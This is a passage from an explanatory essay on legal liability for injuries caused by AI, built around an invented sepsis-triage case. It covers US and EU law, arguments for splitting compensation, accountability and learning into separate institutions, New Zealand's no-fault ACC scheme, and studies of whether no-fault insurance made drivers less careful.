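# Separating compensation, accountability and learning after injuries caused by AI

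## What does liability do when AI injures someone, and what would splitting it up mean?

When an AI system injures a person, the usual legal remedy is a lawsuit under tort law, which lets people sue whoever wrongfully caused them harm. Lawyers and economists expect such a suit to serve four purposes. Compensation is money, care and rehabilitation for the injured person. Accountability means making whoever is responsible explain what happened, be judged and, where warranted, face a sanction. Deterrence is the effect of expected costs or penalties on how much care people and companies take. Learning means finding out why the injury happened and changing practice so that it does not recur. A single lawsuit is expected to serve all four purposes by deciding whether the defendant wronged the plaintiff.

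For more than fifty years, some scholars of injury law have argued that separate institutions would do liability's jobs better, with one body to pay, another to investigate and a third to punish. The idea grew out of road, factory and medical accidents. It matters for AI because wrongdoing is unusually hard to prove there, and when a plaintiff cannot prove it, the lawsuit usually produces no compensation, accountability or learning.

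### A missed case of sepsis

In an invented case, a 52-year-old teacher comes to a hospital emergency department with a fever, a fast pulse and some confusion. She has sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and a delay in giving antibiotics can be disastrous. The hospital's AI triage tool, which uses vital signs and nurses' notes to rank patients by urgency, ranks her low. The nurse, with thirty people waiting, follows the ranking. Five hours later the teacher collapses. She survives, but surgeons amputate both her feet, her kidneys never fully recover, and she cannot go back to work.

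Several organisations contributed to that ranking. A health-software vendor sold the tool, which runs on a general-purpose model from a large AI developer. A contractor connected it to the hospital's records. Hospital staff chose the score at which it raises an alarm. Three weeks before the teacher's visit, the AI developer released a new version of its model, and the vendor passed the update on to its customers.

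She sues the hospital and the vendor, and her lawyer first looks for fault. In the United States, everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people, and breaching that duty is negligence (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). So the lawyer asks whether a careful hospital would have bought this tool, set the alarm where it did and let a busy nurse rely on it, and whether the vendor tested the update properly. Both defendants have plausible answers, since the tool passed its trials and on average ranks patients better than nurses do.

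Soyer and Tettenborn (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and civil liability*, identify a problem in English law: negligence depends on a person who ought to have spotted that something was wrong. The teacher would have an ordinary claim if the nurse had carelessly misread the signs herself, but may have none if the tool makes the same mistake and nobody had reason to notice. They think that result cannot be right, and propose strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for death and personal injury.

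Her lawyer could also argue that the tool was defective. US product liability law mixes strict and negligence-like rules, varies by state and applies only to products. When van der Merwe and colleagues wrote, the most common view among the few courts that had considered software was that it is not a product unless it is built into a physical one. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let a design-defect claim go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) presents the ruling as rejecting the blanket argument that software falls outside product law. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* is more cautious, noting that whether the chatbot was a product remained open and that the case settled before the court reached the merits. On either account,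 a lawyer can now plead defect against an AI company but cannot count on winning the point.

Even if the triage tool is a product, it is unclear what counts as a defect in it. Every sepsis alarm trades missed cases against false alarms, so a single miss is weak evidence of a defect. A run of misses after the update would be stronger evidence, but it would show up only in the vendor's data and other hospitals' records.

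Causation has two links, and both are hard to prove. The low ranking might have come from the new model, the vendor's instructions to it, a blood-pressure reading that the contractor's connection dropped, or the hospital's own alarm setting. Nobody can simply tell the reason from the model's internal calculations, and by the time of a trial the vendor may have replaced that version several times. The second link is medical. Experts will disagree about whether she would have kept her feet if a doctor had given her antibiotics in the first hour, as they disagreed about such questions in malpractice cases before AI.

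In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) studies a harder version of the problem, in which AI agents carry out many steps on a user's behalf and neither the user nor the developer foresaw the harmful step. Yao proposes that courts use the stored log to find where the interaction departed from what the user had authorised. A log would also help the teacher, if someone kept one, because it could show which version ranked her and on what inputs. Yao also points to a California statute, AB 316, which bars defendants from pleading the AI's autonomous operation as a standalone defence but leaves open how to divide the blame among several companies.

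A court will most likely never rule on any of this. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that parties settle the vast majority of viable tort claims before judgment, and that cases that reach judgment can take years or even decades. If the teacher settles in the fourth year, her lawyer takes a share, an insurer pays most of the rest, nobody admits anything, and the terms are confidential. The vendor has fixed the tool by then, but other hospitals that ran the same update never learn why.

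People are now filing similar suits in real life. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a Florida pastor's allegation that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for tapering off the drug that was keeping her alive.

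### The rules in December 2026

In the United States the baseline is each state's ordinary law, centred on negligence. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends this arrangement, arguing that general-purpose models are used in so many settings that a flexible standard suits them better than a specialised one. He would add a malfunction rule that lets a plaintiff reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safe performance. The teacher would benefit only if her lawyer could show that this miss was a malfunction rather than part of the error rate everyone had accepted. Ramakrishnan also concedes a serious problem that no change in liability rules would fully solve: the threat of liability gives AI developers a reason not to investigate or disclose the risks of their own systems.

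Nobody has yet written the US rules down in one place. The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers whose restatements of the common law carry weight with judges, began its *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* in October 2024, and advisers were still meeting over a draft in June 2026. In Congress, Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A House Democrat has floated a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Meanwhile, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on one day in October 2026, and several private plaintiffs sued it the same week (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

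Europe has gone further for claims about defects. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Products placed on the market earlier stay under the 1985 directive it replaces. Some commentary gives a different start date because the first published text covered products placed on the market "after 9 December". Combined with the transitional rule, this wording left products launched on 9 December under neither directive. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed it to "after 8 December".

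Several of the teacher's problems shrink under the new directive, assuming her hospital's tool is recent enough to fall under it:

- Software is a product, and when judges assess defectiveness they take account of a system's ability to go on learning. For a product whose very purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to fulfil that purpose also counts.
- Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence. If it does not, the court presumes a defect.
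- Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the defendant may rebut the presumption.
- A manufacturer cannot escape by showing that the defect arose after the sale if it came from a software update within the manufacturer's control.
- Where several companies are liable for the same damage, she can recover the whole from any one of them and leave them to sort out the shares.

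The manufacturer keeps one defence that could matter a great deal for AI. It is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific knowledge, while the product was under its control, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states may remove this defence for particular categories of product. They may also pay victims through a compensation scheme, preferably one without public money, when nobody is liable under the directive or the liable company is insolvent.

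The directive does little about the hospital. Unless it built or substantially modified the tool, the hospital is a user, and the teacher's claim against it rests on national fault law. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have eased the burden of proof in such claims. On 11 February 2025 the European Commission signalled that it would drop the proposal because there was "no foreseeable agreement", as quoted in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July, and its official notice, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), appeared on 6 October.

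The argument has since reopened. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability legislation, while the centre-right answered that the EU's AI Act is enough. The AI Act is a regulatory statute. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), an interviewed guest explains that since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from the makers of general-purpose models and to fine them. None of a fine on the AI developer would go to the teacher. Europe therefore already handles punishment and compensation separately, though it did not set out to do so.

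### Taking the jobs apart

The classic theoretical case for separation comes from Guido Calabresi, a law professor and later a federal judge, in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He proposed that accident law should minimise the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them, and he divided that cost into three parts. The first is the harm itself, which falls when people take more care or do fewer dangerous things. The second is the further hardship when a loss lands on someone who cannot bear it, which falls when many people share the loss. The third is the expense of running the system. The best way to reduce one cost may raise another, and Calabresi's framework does not require an injurer to pay the same sum that the victim receives. The teacher needs dialysis and an income even if the vendor was not careless, and the vendor's incentive should depend on the risks it creates rather than on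 whether this patient sues.

In a 1985 article, "Doing Away with Tort Law", the Berkeley law professor Stephen Sugarman proposed ending personal-injury suits, widening social insurance to cover the losses, and leaving safety to regulators. He argued that tort suits compensate few victims at great expense and add little to the reasons people already have for taking care: their own safety, conscience, the market and regulation. The evidence on whether such suits deter carelessness is mixed. Governments had already adopted parts of his idea, first for injuries at work and then, after a Royal Commission reported in 1967, more broadly in New Zealand.

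Under a full split, a no-fault scheme, meaning a fund or insurer that pays for covered injuries without proof that anyone did wrong, would meet the teacher's medical costs and part of her lost income within months. In return, she would probably lose the right to sue for the same injury. An investigation board, a public body that finds causes without assigning blame or liability, would collect the logs, test the update and warn every other hospital that uses the tool. It could also look into near misses, such as a wrong ranking that a nurse caught in time, which almost never reach a court because nobody suffered damage. A disciplinary, regulatory or criminal process would decide whether the vendor or the hospital deserved punishment. Each body could set its own standard of proof, so the fund could require only evidence that her injury is of a kind it covers, while a tribunal that can end someone's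 career should require much stronger evidence.

### Why the jobs might belong together

Many tort theorists think the purpose of a lawsuit is for one person to answer to another, so they reject the premise that liability is a clumsy bundle of public services. On the corrective justice view, which Ernest Weinrib developed from Aristotle, a wrong creates a relation between two particular people, and the wrongdoer owes the victim repair because of that relation. In their civil recourse theory, John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky instead emphasize the power that the law gives the victim. She can decide for herself to call the wrongdoer to account, and the state must help her do it.

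Under both theories, the split leaves something out, because nobody in the three institutions owes the teacher an answer. Her compensation comes from levy-payers who did her no wrong. The board writes for the industry. The sanction process is between the vendor and the state, and she is at most a witness in it.

This objection is strong in principle but weaker against tort as people experience it. If insurers pay and cases settle without explanation, most victims do not get an answer from a lawsuit either. Defenders can reply that the power to sue matters even when the victim settles, since it makes the defendant negotiate. The theorists also disagree among themselves. Jules Coleman, another theorist of corrective justice, accepted that a wrongdoer may have no duty to repair a loss where a community has adopted some other practice for dealing with such losses. AI also challenges the objection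 because some of these injuries may have no wrongdoer. If every company in the teacher's case took reasonable care, neither theory gives her a claim, even though she is still unable to work.

A more practical argument for keeping lawsuits is that regulation might not fully replace them. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort if they could have only one, but they want both. Courts across many states are harder for an industry to capture than one agency, and a court can judge a new kind of harm before a regulator has written a rule about it.

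### Deterrence has no institution of its own

The split gives compensation to the fund, learning to the board and accountability to the sanction process, but it gives deterrence to none of them. Lawsuits deter as a by-product, because a company that pays the victim has a reason to avoid the next injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues list three ways for the law to push developers towards care: rules set in advance, penalties for breaking them, and damages after harm. A bar on suing removes the damages.

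Suppose the vendor could add a second check on every ranking for $400,000 a year, and that the check would prevent two injuries a year, each costing the victim $1 million. The check is worth adding because it prevents far more harm than it costs. If one victim in four sues and recovers in full, the check saves the vendor an average of $500,000 a year in damages, so the vendor adds it. If a fund replaced the lawsuits and paid every victim in full from equal levies on fifty vendors, the check would save the fund $2 million a year but reduce this vendor's levy by only $40,000. The vendor would then have no financial reason to add it.

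Lawsuits do not always give the better result, however. If opaque models and complex supply chains cut the share of victims who win to one in six, the check saves the vendor only about $333,000, so the vendor skips it under tort as well. The harder AI injuries are to prove, the less deterrence is lost by giving up lawsuits.

Designers of a split can try to restore the incentive to prevent injuries, but each way of doing so makes the work of one of the three institutions harder. Experience rating sets each payer's levy partly by the cost of the injuries it caused. If the fund charged this vendor directly for 30 per cent of those costs, the check would save the vendor at least $600,000, so the vendor would install it. But the vendor would then have a reason to dispute claims, which would slow down payment to people like the teacher. Recourse, the fund's right to recover what it paid from the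 party responsible, makes that party bear the full cost of its carelessness, but it also brings back the need to prove who was responsible. Heavier fines do not depend on the victim's claim, but they give engineers a reason to say less to the investigation board.

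## How does New Zealand pay for injuries without lawsuits?

New Zealand ended most lawsuits over personal injury in 1974. Since then a public insurer, now called the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), has paid for injuries regardless of who caused them. Other countries run no-fault schemes for particular groups, such as patients or workers. *The Nineteen-Seventies*, a history of the reform, says the arguments for completely replacing lawsuits for damages "carried the day in New Zealand and nowhere else". The scheme is therefore the longest test of what happens when compensation no longer depends on fault.

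### The Woodhouse report

In September 1966 the government asked a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry led by the judge Owen Woodhouse, how the country should compensate injured workers. Its report, *Compensation for Personal Injury in New Zealand* (Woodhouse, Bockett and Parsons, 1967), proposed covering every injured person, wherever the accident happened, and abolishing lawsuits for personal injury damages. The commissioners pointed out that a worker who slipped in the factory shower-room could claim workers' compensation and perhaps damages, but might get nothing if he slipped the same way at home that evening.

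The commissioners called the negligence action "a form of lottery" and collected figures to show it. In the 12 years to 1965, fewer than one in a hundred people injured in industrial accidents won damages. Of 364 injury actions begun in Wellington in 1962 and 1963, 61 reached trial and the plaintiff won outright in 22. On average, 13 to 14 months passed between the accident and the first formal step in court, and cases that went to trial took about six months more. The commissioners thought administration and legal charges probably absorbed more than 40 per cent of the money paid into the system. Plaintiffs also had a reason to delay returning to work, because an early recovery could reduce their damages.

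Some of these figures make the old system look worse than it was. Most industrial injuries were minor, and workers' compensation already paid something for them without proof of fault. Insurers settled nearly two-thirds of the industrial damages claims made to them in 1964, so losing at trial was not the usual outcome. The delays and the cost are harder to discount.

The commissioners also disputed the idea that damages express blame. Courts measure negligence against an imaginary reasonable person, so someone can be liable for a slip that no one would call immoral, and the size of the award depends on the harm rather than the conduct. Insurance was compulsory for employers and motorists, so those defendants did not pay the damages themselves. For the same reason, the commissioners dismissed the claim that lawsuits make people careful, and said that fines, licence bans and prison should be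 used to deter carelessness instead.

They set out five principles for a replacement:

- Community responsibility: since everyone benefits from work, roads and other risky activities, everyone should share the cost of the injuries that result.
- Comprehensive entitlement: people with equal losses should get equal treatment, whatever caused the injury.
- Complete rehabilitation: the scheme should actively help people to recover and return to work.
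- Real compensation: payments should reflect lost income, last as long as the incapacity, and recognise permanent impairment as a loss in itself.
- Administrative efficiency: decisions should be quick, consistent and cheap to make.

Parliament passed the Accident Compensation Act in 1972. It covered earners injured at work or elsewhere, and people hurt in motor accidents. A 1973 amendment added students, people without paid work and visitors before the scheme opened on 1 April 1974. Politicians did not adopt all of the commission's plan. *A Retrospective on the Woodhouse Report*, a lecture by former prime minister Palmer, traces how far they departed from it.

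### Making a claim

If the teacher whose sepsis the hospital's AI tool missed had lived in Auckland, she could have started a claim without a lawyer. Her doctor would have sent ACC a claim form, and ACC staff would have decided whether the scheme covered her injury. The law gives staff 21 days to decide a simple claim and treats the claim as accepted if they miss the deadline. Claims for injuries from medical treatment take longer because staff need clinical records and often an outside expert's opinion.

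If ACC accepted her claim, it would pay for her treatment and replace 80 per cent of her earnings, up to a ceiling, from the second week off work. For an injury at work, the employer pays for the first week. ACC could also pay for rehabilitation, such as artificial limbs, help at home, alterations to her house and retraining. Because she lost both feet, she would also receive a lump sum for permanent impairment, which ACC pays when an assessor rates it at 10 per cent or more of the whole person. Parliament removed lump sums in 1992 and restored them in the 2001 Act that still governs the scheme. None of this money is specifically for pain and suffering.

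Her earnings payments could continue until pension age, but ACC can stop them earlier if it finds she can work 30 hours a week in a job that suits her training and experience. ACC does not have to show that such a job is available. The Woodhouse plan offered more security, because later reviews could raise a permanent pension but never cut it.

A claimant who disagrees with ACC can ask for an independent review and then appeal to the District Court. This is hard in practice because disputes about the cause of an injury usually depend on medical evidence that ACC can afford and the claimant often cannot. The New Zealand Law Society's *ACC vision still not achieved after fifty years* (2017) praised the vision of the Woodhouse report but described real problems with access to justice in the system that followed.

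In return for this cover, the teacher would lose the right to sue the hospital or the vendor for compensation. The main exception is exemplary damages, which courts award to punish a defendant rather than to compensate for a loss. They are rare in injury cases. In *Couch v Attorney-General* (2010), the Supreme Court held that in negligence claims the defendant must have consciously run the risk of causing harm, so even gross carelessness is not enough. Disciplinary bodies and prosecutors can still act separately from ACC.

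### Who pays, and whether the money is enough

ACC keeps five accounts, and the law does not let one subsidise another. Employers and self-employed people pay levies for injuries at work. Everyone who earns pays a levy for injuries outside work, which the state collects with income tax. Motorists pay for road injuries through petrol and vehicle licensing, and general taxation covers injuries to people who are not earning. The fifth account pays for treatment injuries with money from the earners' levy and taxes. Hospitals, doctors and makers of medical devices therefore do not pay more into that account when they injure more patients.

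ACC's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) records more than 2.1 million new claims in the year to June 2025. Most were for minor injuries, and only about 107,000 led to a first payment of weekly compensation. According to HRD's *Injuries cost New Zealand economy $8.7 billion in 2025*, ACC supported 1.6 million people in calendar 2025, in a country of a little over five million. The annual report's main results don't include an overall acceptance rate, but the chief executive writes that ACC accepts more than two million claims a year, which would mean that it turns down about one in twenty at most. Between 1992 and 2000, ACC accepted only 43 per cent of claims for medical injury.

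The scheme cost NZ$8.1 billion in payments and services in 2024/25, 14 per cent more than the year before. ACC is supposed to collect enough each year to meet the lifetime cost of that year's injuries, so it holds an investment fund. In June 2025 the fund stood at $51.1 billion, against an estimated $63.6 billion that ACC will need for people already injured. The accounts for work and motor injuries were fully funded, while those for earners' other injuries and for non-earners were not. A fall of one percentage point in interest rates would add $9.5 billion to the estimate.

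Part of the shortfall comes from people staying on the scheme for longer. In January 2026 ACC published a turnaround plan to avert a $26 billion deficit, and RNZ's *ACC's plan to avoid $26 billion deficit* (2026) reports that the board chair blamed slower returns to work, particularly after non-serious injuries. ACC's *March 2026 Quarterly Performance Report* (2026) shows a smaller deficit since then, at $62 million for the first nine months of the financial year, compared with $1.5 billion for the whole of 2024/25 and $7.2 billion the year before.

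### From medical error to treatment injury

The 1972 Act did not define medical accidents, the area the commissioners had thought about least. In 1992 Parliament set two routes to cover, and for the next thirteen years medical injury was the one area where cover could depend on fault. *Compensation for medical injury in New Zealand* (Davis, Lay-Yee and colleagues, 2002) describes both routes. "Medical error" meant that a health professional had failed to meet a reasonable standard of care, or had negligently failed to diagnose the patient or obtain consent. "Medical mishap" covered patients who had been treated properly, but only if the outcome was both rare and severe. Rare meant expected in fewer than one case in a hundred, and severe meant death, at least 14 days in hospital, or significant disability for more than 28 days.

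A patient with a common or moderate injury therefore had to show that someone had been careless, much as in a lawsuit. Her claim also depended on that clinician's help and records. Davis and colleagues suggest that clinicians helped more readily with mishap claims than with claims that reflected badly on them, and that ACC avoided error findings because doctors were likely to contest them. The researchers' own reviewers found error in 38 of a set of Auckland claims, while ACC had found it in 17.

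The government replaced both routes with a single category, "treatment injury", from July 2005. It wanted medical claims to be no-fault, like the rest of the scheme. It also hoped that if claims no longer carried a finding against clinicians, decisions would be quicker and clinicians would be more open about what had gone wrong. A treatment injury is one that treatment caused and that was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of it, given the patient's underlying condition and the clinical knowledge of the time. "Treatment" includes a failure to treat in time and the failure of equipment used in treatment. The definition excludes injuries that come wholly or substantially from the patient's underlying condition, and those due solely to a decision about allocating resources.

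ACC still has to be satisfied that treatment, or the lack of it, caused the injury. In *ACC v Ambros* (2007), the Court of Appeal kept the burden of proving this on the claimant, although it let judges draw inferences where medical science is uncertain. The teacher would no longer have to show that anyone was careless, but she would still need evidence that the five-hour delay, rather than the sepsis itself, caused the loss of her feet. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) therefore go too far when they write, in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, that the claimant need not show a causal link, only that the injury was not a usual consequence of treatment. Their report that the reform widened access to compensation and raised its cost is better supported.

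### How many harmed patients claim?

Removing the need to sue ought to bring in many more claims. Davis and colleagues tested this for the Auckland region in 1995. Nurses screened 1,575 randomly sampled records of admissions to three public hospitals, and senior doctors then reviewed the suspicious ones. They found 142 patients whom health care had harmed, and judged that 27 of these met the scheme's rules for compensation. The researchers scaled this up to about 3,000 compensable injuries in the region that year. Patients had made about 150 such claims, or roughly one for every twenty injuries. (Taken literally, 27 records in 1,575 would make it about one in seventeen.)

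Research in the United States had found that fewer than 2 per cent of negligent hospital injuries led to a claim. Davis and colleagues concluded that New Zealand's rate was not markedly higher.

Compared with all patients harmed, successful claimants were younger, more often women, and more likely to have had surgery, while serious injuries and injuries due to poor care were underrepresented. Unsuccessful claimants had much the same profile, so these differences arose mainly from who claimed, rather than from which claims were accepted. The researchers suggest that older patients had little to gain, since the scheme paid no lump sums at the time and retired people had no earnings to replace. Many patients also probably never knew that treatment had harmed them, since the doctors in the study had to work it out from the records.

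The study did not match individual injuries to individual claims, and it left out specialist and private hospitals. It also describes the rules before 2005, so one in twenty is not today's rate. But it shows that a no-fault scheme can leave most harmed patients without compensation even when they do not have to sue.

Unequal access is also a problem outside hospitals. ACC registered about 274 claims per 1,000 Māori in 2024/25, 1.5 more than the year before, while the rate for non-Māori rose by 9.3. ACC does not know how many injured people never claim, but the 2025/26 New Zealand Health Survey will collect data that should help it find out.

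### Where cover stops

The scheme covers personal injury, and the 2001 Act defines this narrowly:

- Physical injury counts if it comes from an accident, which usually means a sudden event involving a force from outside the body, or from treatment.
- Disease, infection and gradual wear count only if work or treatment caused them, or if they follow from an injury that the scheme already covers.
- Mental injury counts in three cases: when it results from the person's own covered physical injury, when it results from one of a list of sexual crimes, or when the person directly experienced, saw or heard a sudden traumatic event at work.

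The scheme does not cover distress, stress or loss of enjoyment on their own. A train driver who develops post-traumatic stress after a death on the line can claim, but a passenger on the platform who saw it and became just as ill cannot. The passenger may be able to sue, because the bar on suing applies only to injuries the scheme covers. In 1998 the Court of Appeal let an American tourist sue for the mental harm he suffered after watching his wife die in a rafting accident near Queenstown.

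The main complaint is that people disabled by illness can get much less than people disabled by injury. A 45-year-old who can no longer work after a fall receives 80 per cent of her earnings, whatever her husband makes. If a stroke disables her instead, she gets a flat-rate benefit that shrinks or disappears if her husband earns enough. The commissioners anticipated this objection, writing about the exclusion of sickness that "In logic there is no answer", and *Beyond Woodhouse* argues that the reasoning behind their principles extends beyond accidents.

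They left out sickness for practical reasons. They thought it wiser to make the change in two steps, the existing injury schemes urgently needed repair, and nobody had the statistics to estimate what covering sickness would cost. The scheme was never extended to sickness, although a Labour government introduced a bill to cover incapacity from illness shortly before it lost the 1990 election. Another Labour government planned insurance for illness and redundancy but shelved it in 2023.

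Defenders of the boundary between injury and illness also argue that injured people gave up a right to sue, while most sick people had no such right. That is true of someone hit by a car, but the scheme also covers a person who falls off a ladder at home and had nobody to sue. Cost is a stronger argument for the boundary. ACC already struggles to fund injury claims, and extending similar payments to illness would add a very large group of claimants. Levies on work or driving could not fairly fund their care.

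Politicians and judges have also moved the boundary for particular groups. Inside Government's *First reading for maternal birth injuries Bill* reports that Carmel Sepuloni, the minister for ACC, said the previous government had restricted cover in 2010 to reduce costs. Her bill added cover for a list of injuries to women giving birth, and it passed in September 2022 with every party in favour, according to The Hugo Group. The new cover applies only to births from October 2022, so women with the same injuries from earlier births have no claim under it.

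In December 2023 the Court of Appeal widened access to earnings payments for survivors of sexual abuse who cannot work or study. The judgment led ACC to add $3.6 billion to its estimated liabilities. Insurance Business' *ACC's rehabilitation gains mask a growing levy risk* reports that by August 2026 ministers were consulting on a bill about the scheme's boundaries that could limit such growth. Survivors could lose payments if the bill narrows the ruling, and otherwise levy-payers and taxpayers will have to meet the cost.

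## Do people take less care when they cannot be sued?

Under New Zealand's scheme, a hospital that injures more patients does not pay more, and its patients cannot sue it. The economic theory of liability predicts that such a hospital will take less care and injure more people. Researchers have tested this prediction on drivers, doctors and employers, with different results. Road deaths appear to have risen in several places where no-fault insurance replaced lawsuits and dangerous drivers stopped paying higher premiums. Most studies of doctors find that the threat of a lawsuit makes little difference to how patients fare. Employers seem to respond when their premiums rise with workplace injuries, even where workers cannot sue. Evidence is scarcest for companies that design products, which are the closest match to AI developers.

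Schwartz (1994), in *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law*, reviewed the older studies group by group and concluded that lawsuits prevent some carelessness but leave a good deal of it in place. Scholars often confuse this with the stronger claim that lawsuits produce the amount of care that economic models predict. Schwartz rejected that claim because he found plenty of negligence among drivers, doctors and manufacturers, who could all be sued.

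Any such study has to account for how insurance rules change what people report. In New Zealand, recorded non-fatal injuries rose by 17.2 per cent between 1992 and 1994. Evans and Quigley (2003), in *Accident Compensation*, attribute the rise to a funding change that paid health providers for each accident they reported instead of giving them a block grant. Researchers therefore mostly count deaths, which officials record regardless of who pays. But deaths are rare, so a small change in care is hard to see in the totals.

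### Drivers in New Zealand and Australia

Road deaths in New Zealand fell after injury lawsuits ended in 1974. *Deterrence in Tort and No-Fault* (Brown, 1984) compared deaths before and after the change but could not isolate its effect, because new laws also required seat belts and motorcycle helmets, and the oil crises of the 1970s hit New Zealand especially hard and sharply reduced driving.

Road deaths can fall after a country ends lawsuits even if the reform itself causes deaths. Suppose a country has 800 road deaths a year, and seat belts and expensive petrol alone would reduce that to 600. If ending lawsuits raises the 600 by 16 per cent, 696 people die. The total is still 104 lower than before, even though the reform caused 96 deaths.

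In a 1989 study, McEwin compared road deaths in New Zealand and Australia's Northern Territory, which replaced lawsuits over road injuries with a no-fault plan in 1979, with those in Australian states that kept such lawsuits. He estimated that no-fault raised road deaths by 16 per cent. Swan studied the same two places and estimated a 20 per cent increase.

These large effects come from only two places, one of which had little more than 100,000 people. If anything else raised road deaths there but not in the other states, the estimated effect of no-fault would include those extra deaths. Both places also charged drivers a flat rate regardless of their record, so the two studies measure the combined effect of ending lawsuits and charging flat premiums.

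### Drivers in Quebec and the United States

Quebec made a similar change in 1978, when it ended all lawsuits over road injuries and had a public insurer pay for them without proof of fault. Schwartz describes two before-and-after studies. Gaudry estimated that fatal accidents rose by 7 per cent and injury accidents by almost 32 per cent, while Devlin put both increases at about 10 per cent. The estimates for fatal accidents are close, but those for injury accidents are less reliable, probably because people have more reason to report a crash when an insurer will pay regardless of who caused it.

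Gaudry and Devlin disagreed about the cause. Quebec had also stopped charging teenagers and other risky drivers more, and Gaudry blamed most of the extra deaths on that change, which he thought was unrelated to no-fault itself. Devlin thought flat premiums followed naturally from a no-fault scheme. She also blamed the new guarantee of payment for drivers who crashed through their own carelessness, since they had nobody to sue under the old law.

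Several US states adopted a weaker version in the 1970s. A driver's own insurer pays medical bills and lost wages up to a cap, and the injured person can sue for pain and suffering only if the injury is serious enough. A death usually meets that threshold, so no-fault prevents few lawsuits over fatal crashes. Researchers still count deaths, on the theory that drivers who worry less about small claims will drive less carefully in general and cause more crashes, some of them fatal.

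The US results conflict. In the best-known early study, Elizabeth Landes estimated that strong no-fault laws raised a state's road death rate by more than 10 per cent. Schwartz notes that other researchers seriously criticised her method, and that four studies between 1985 and 1992 found no increase. But in 1994 Sloan and colleagues estimated that a no-fault law barring a quarter of all claims raised road deaths by 18 per cent.

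One difficulty is that states do not adopt no-fault at random. If states with many crashes and expensive claims were more likely to adopt it, a simple comparison would overstate the law's effect on deaths. Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001) tried to correct for this in *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, using data on all US states from 1968 to 1994. In an earlier version, *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance*, they made the same correction with data from 1982 onwards and found significantly higher fatal accident rates under no-fault.

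Cohen and Dehejia, in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities*, used data from 1970 to 1998 and a similar kind of correction. They estimated that the reduced liability under no-fault raised deaths by about 6 per cent, although the paper's non-technical summary says about 10 per cent. In *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents* (2001), however, David Loughran of the research organisation RAND found no significant link between no-fault and fatal accident rates.

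The US evidence leans slightly towards a small increase in deaths. An effect of 6 per cent is hard to detect when a state's road deaths can change by that much from one year to the next. The corrections also depend on assumptions about why states passed these laws, and nobody can fully check those assumptions.

### Why the road results vary

Drivers have a strong reason to take care under any compensation rule, because a crash may kill them. The threat of a lawsuit can only add to that motive, so it would be surprising if ending lawsuits doubled the death rate, and no researcher has found an effect near that size.

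Insurance also weakens the threat of a lawsuit, as the Woodhouse commissioners pointed out, because an insured driver pays mainly through a higher premium. According to NBER's *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, a summary of Cohen and Dehejia's work, road deaths rise by 2 per cent for each percentage-point rise in the share of motorists with insurance. On this evidence, compulsory insurance makes drivers less careful even where everyone can still sue.

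Premiums can restore some of the lost incentive and keep dangerous drivers off the road. Teenagers made up 7 per cent of California's drivers in 1980 and were involved in nearly 17 per cent of injury accidents. By 1990 expensive insurance, along with other factors, had cut their share of drivers to 5 per cent, and they were involved in 12 per cent of accidents. Schwartz attributes part of the fall in the state's road deaths to this change.

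In *Effects of No-Fault Auto Insurance on Safety Incentives*, Winkler (2015) tested the two explanations against each other with data from 29 countries between 2005 and 2010. Limits on charging drivers by their record seemed to reduce care, but no-fault rules did not. He concluded that the combination of no-fault and flat premiums in New Zealand and the Northern Territory makes roads more dangerous. Few places have that combination, and countries differ in many ways that affect road deaths, so his result is suggestive at best. But it fits Gaudry's reading of Quebec and would explain why the largest estimates come from places with flat premiums.

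In *Evidence-free Policy*, a critique of a proposed Australian no-fault scheme, Harrison (2013) argues that no-fault would reduce care even if premiums had always been flat, for a reason much like Devlin's second.

Other penalties can partly replace the threat of a lawsuit as a reason to take care. Quebec drivers cannot sue each other over injuries, but *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving*, a study of the province's public insurance plan by Dionne, Pinquet and colleagues, found that they became more careful as they accumulated demerit points for traffic violations and came closer to losing their licences.

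### Doctors

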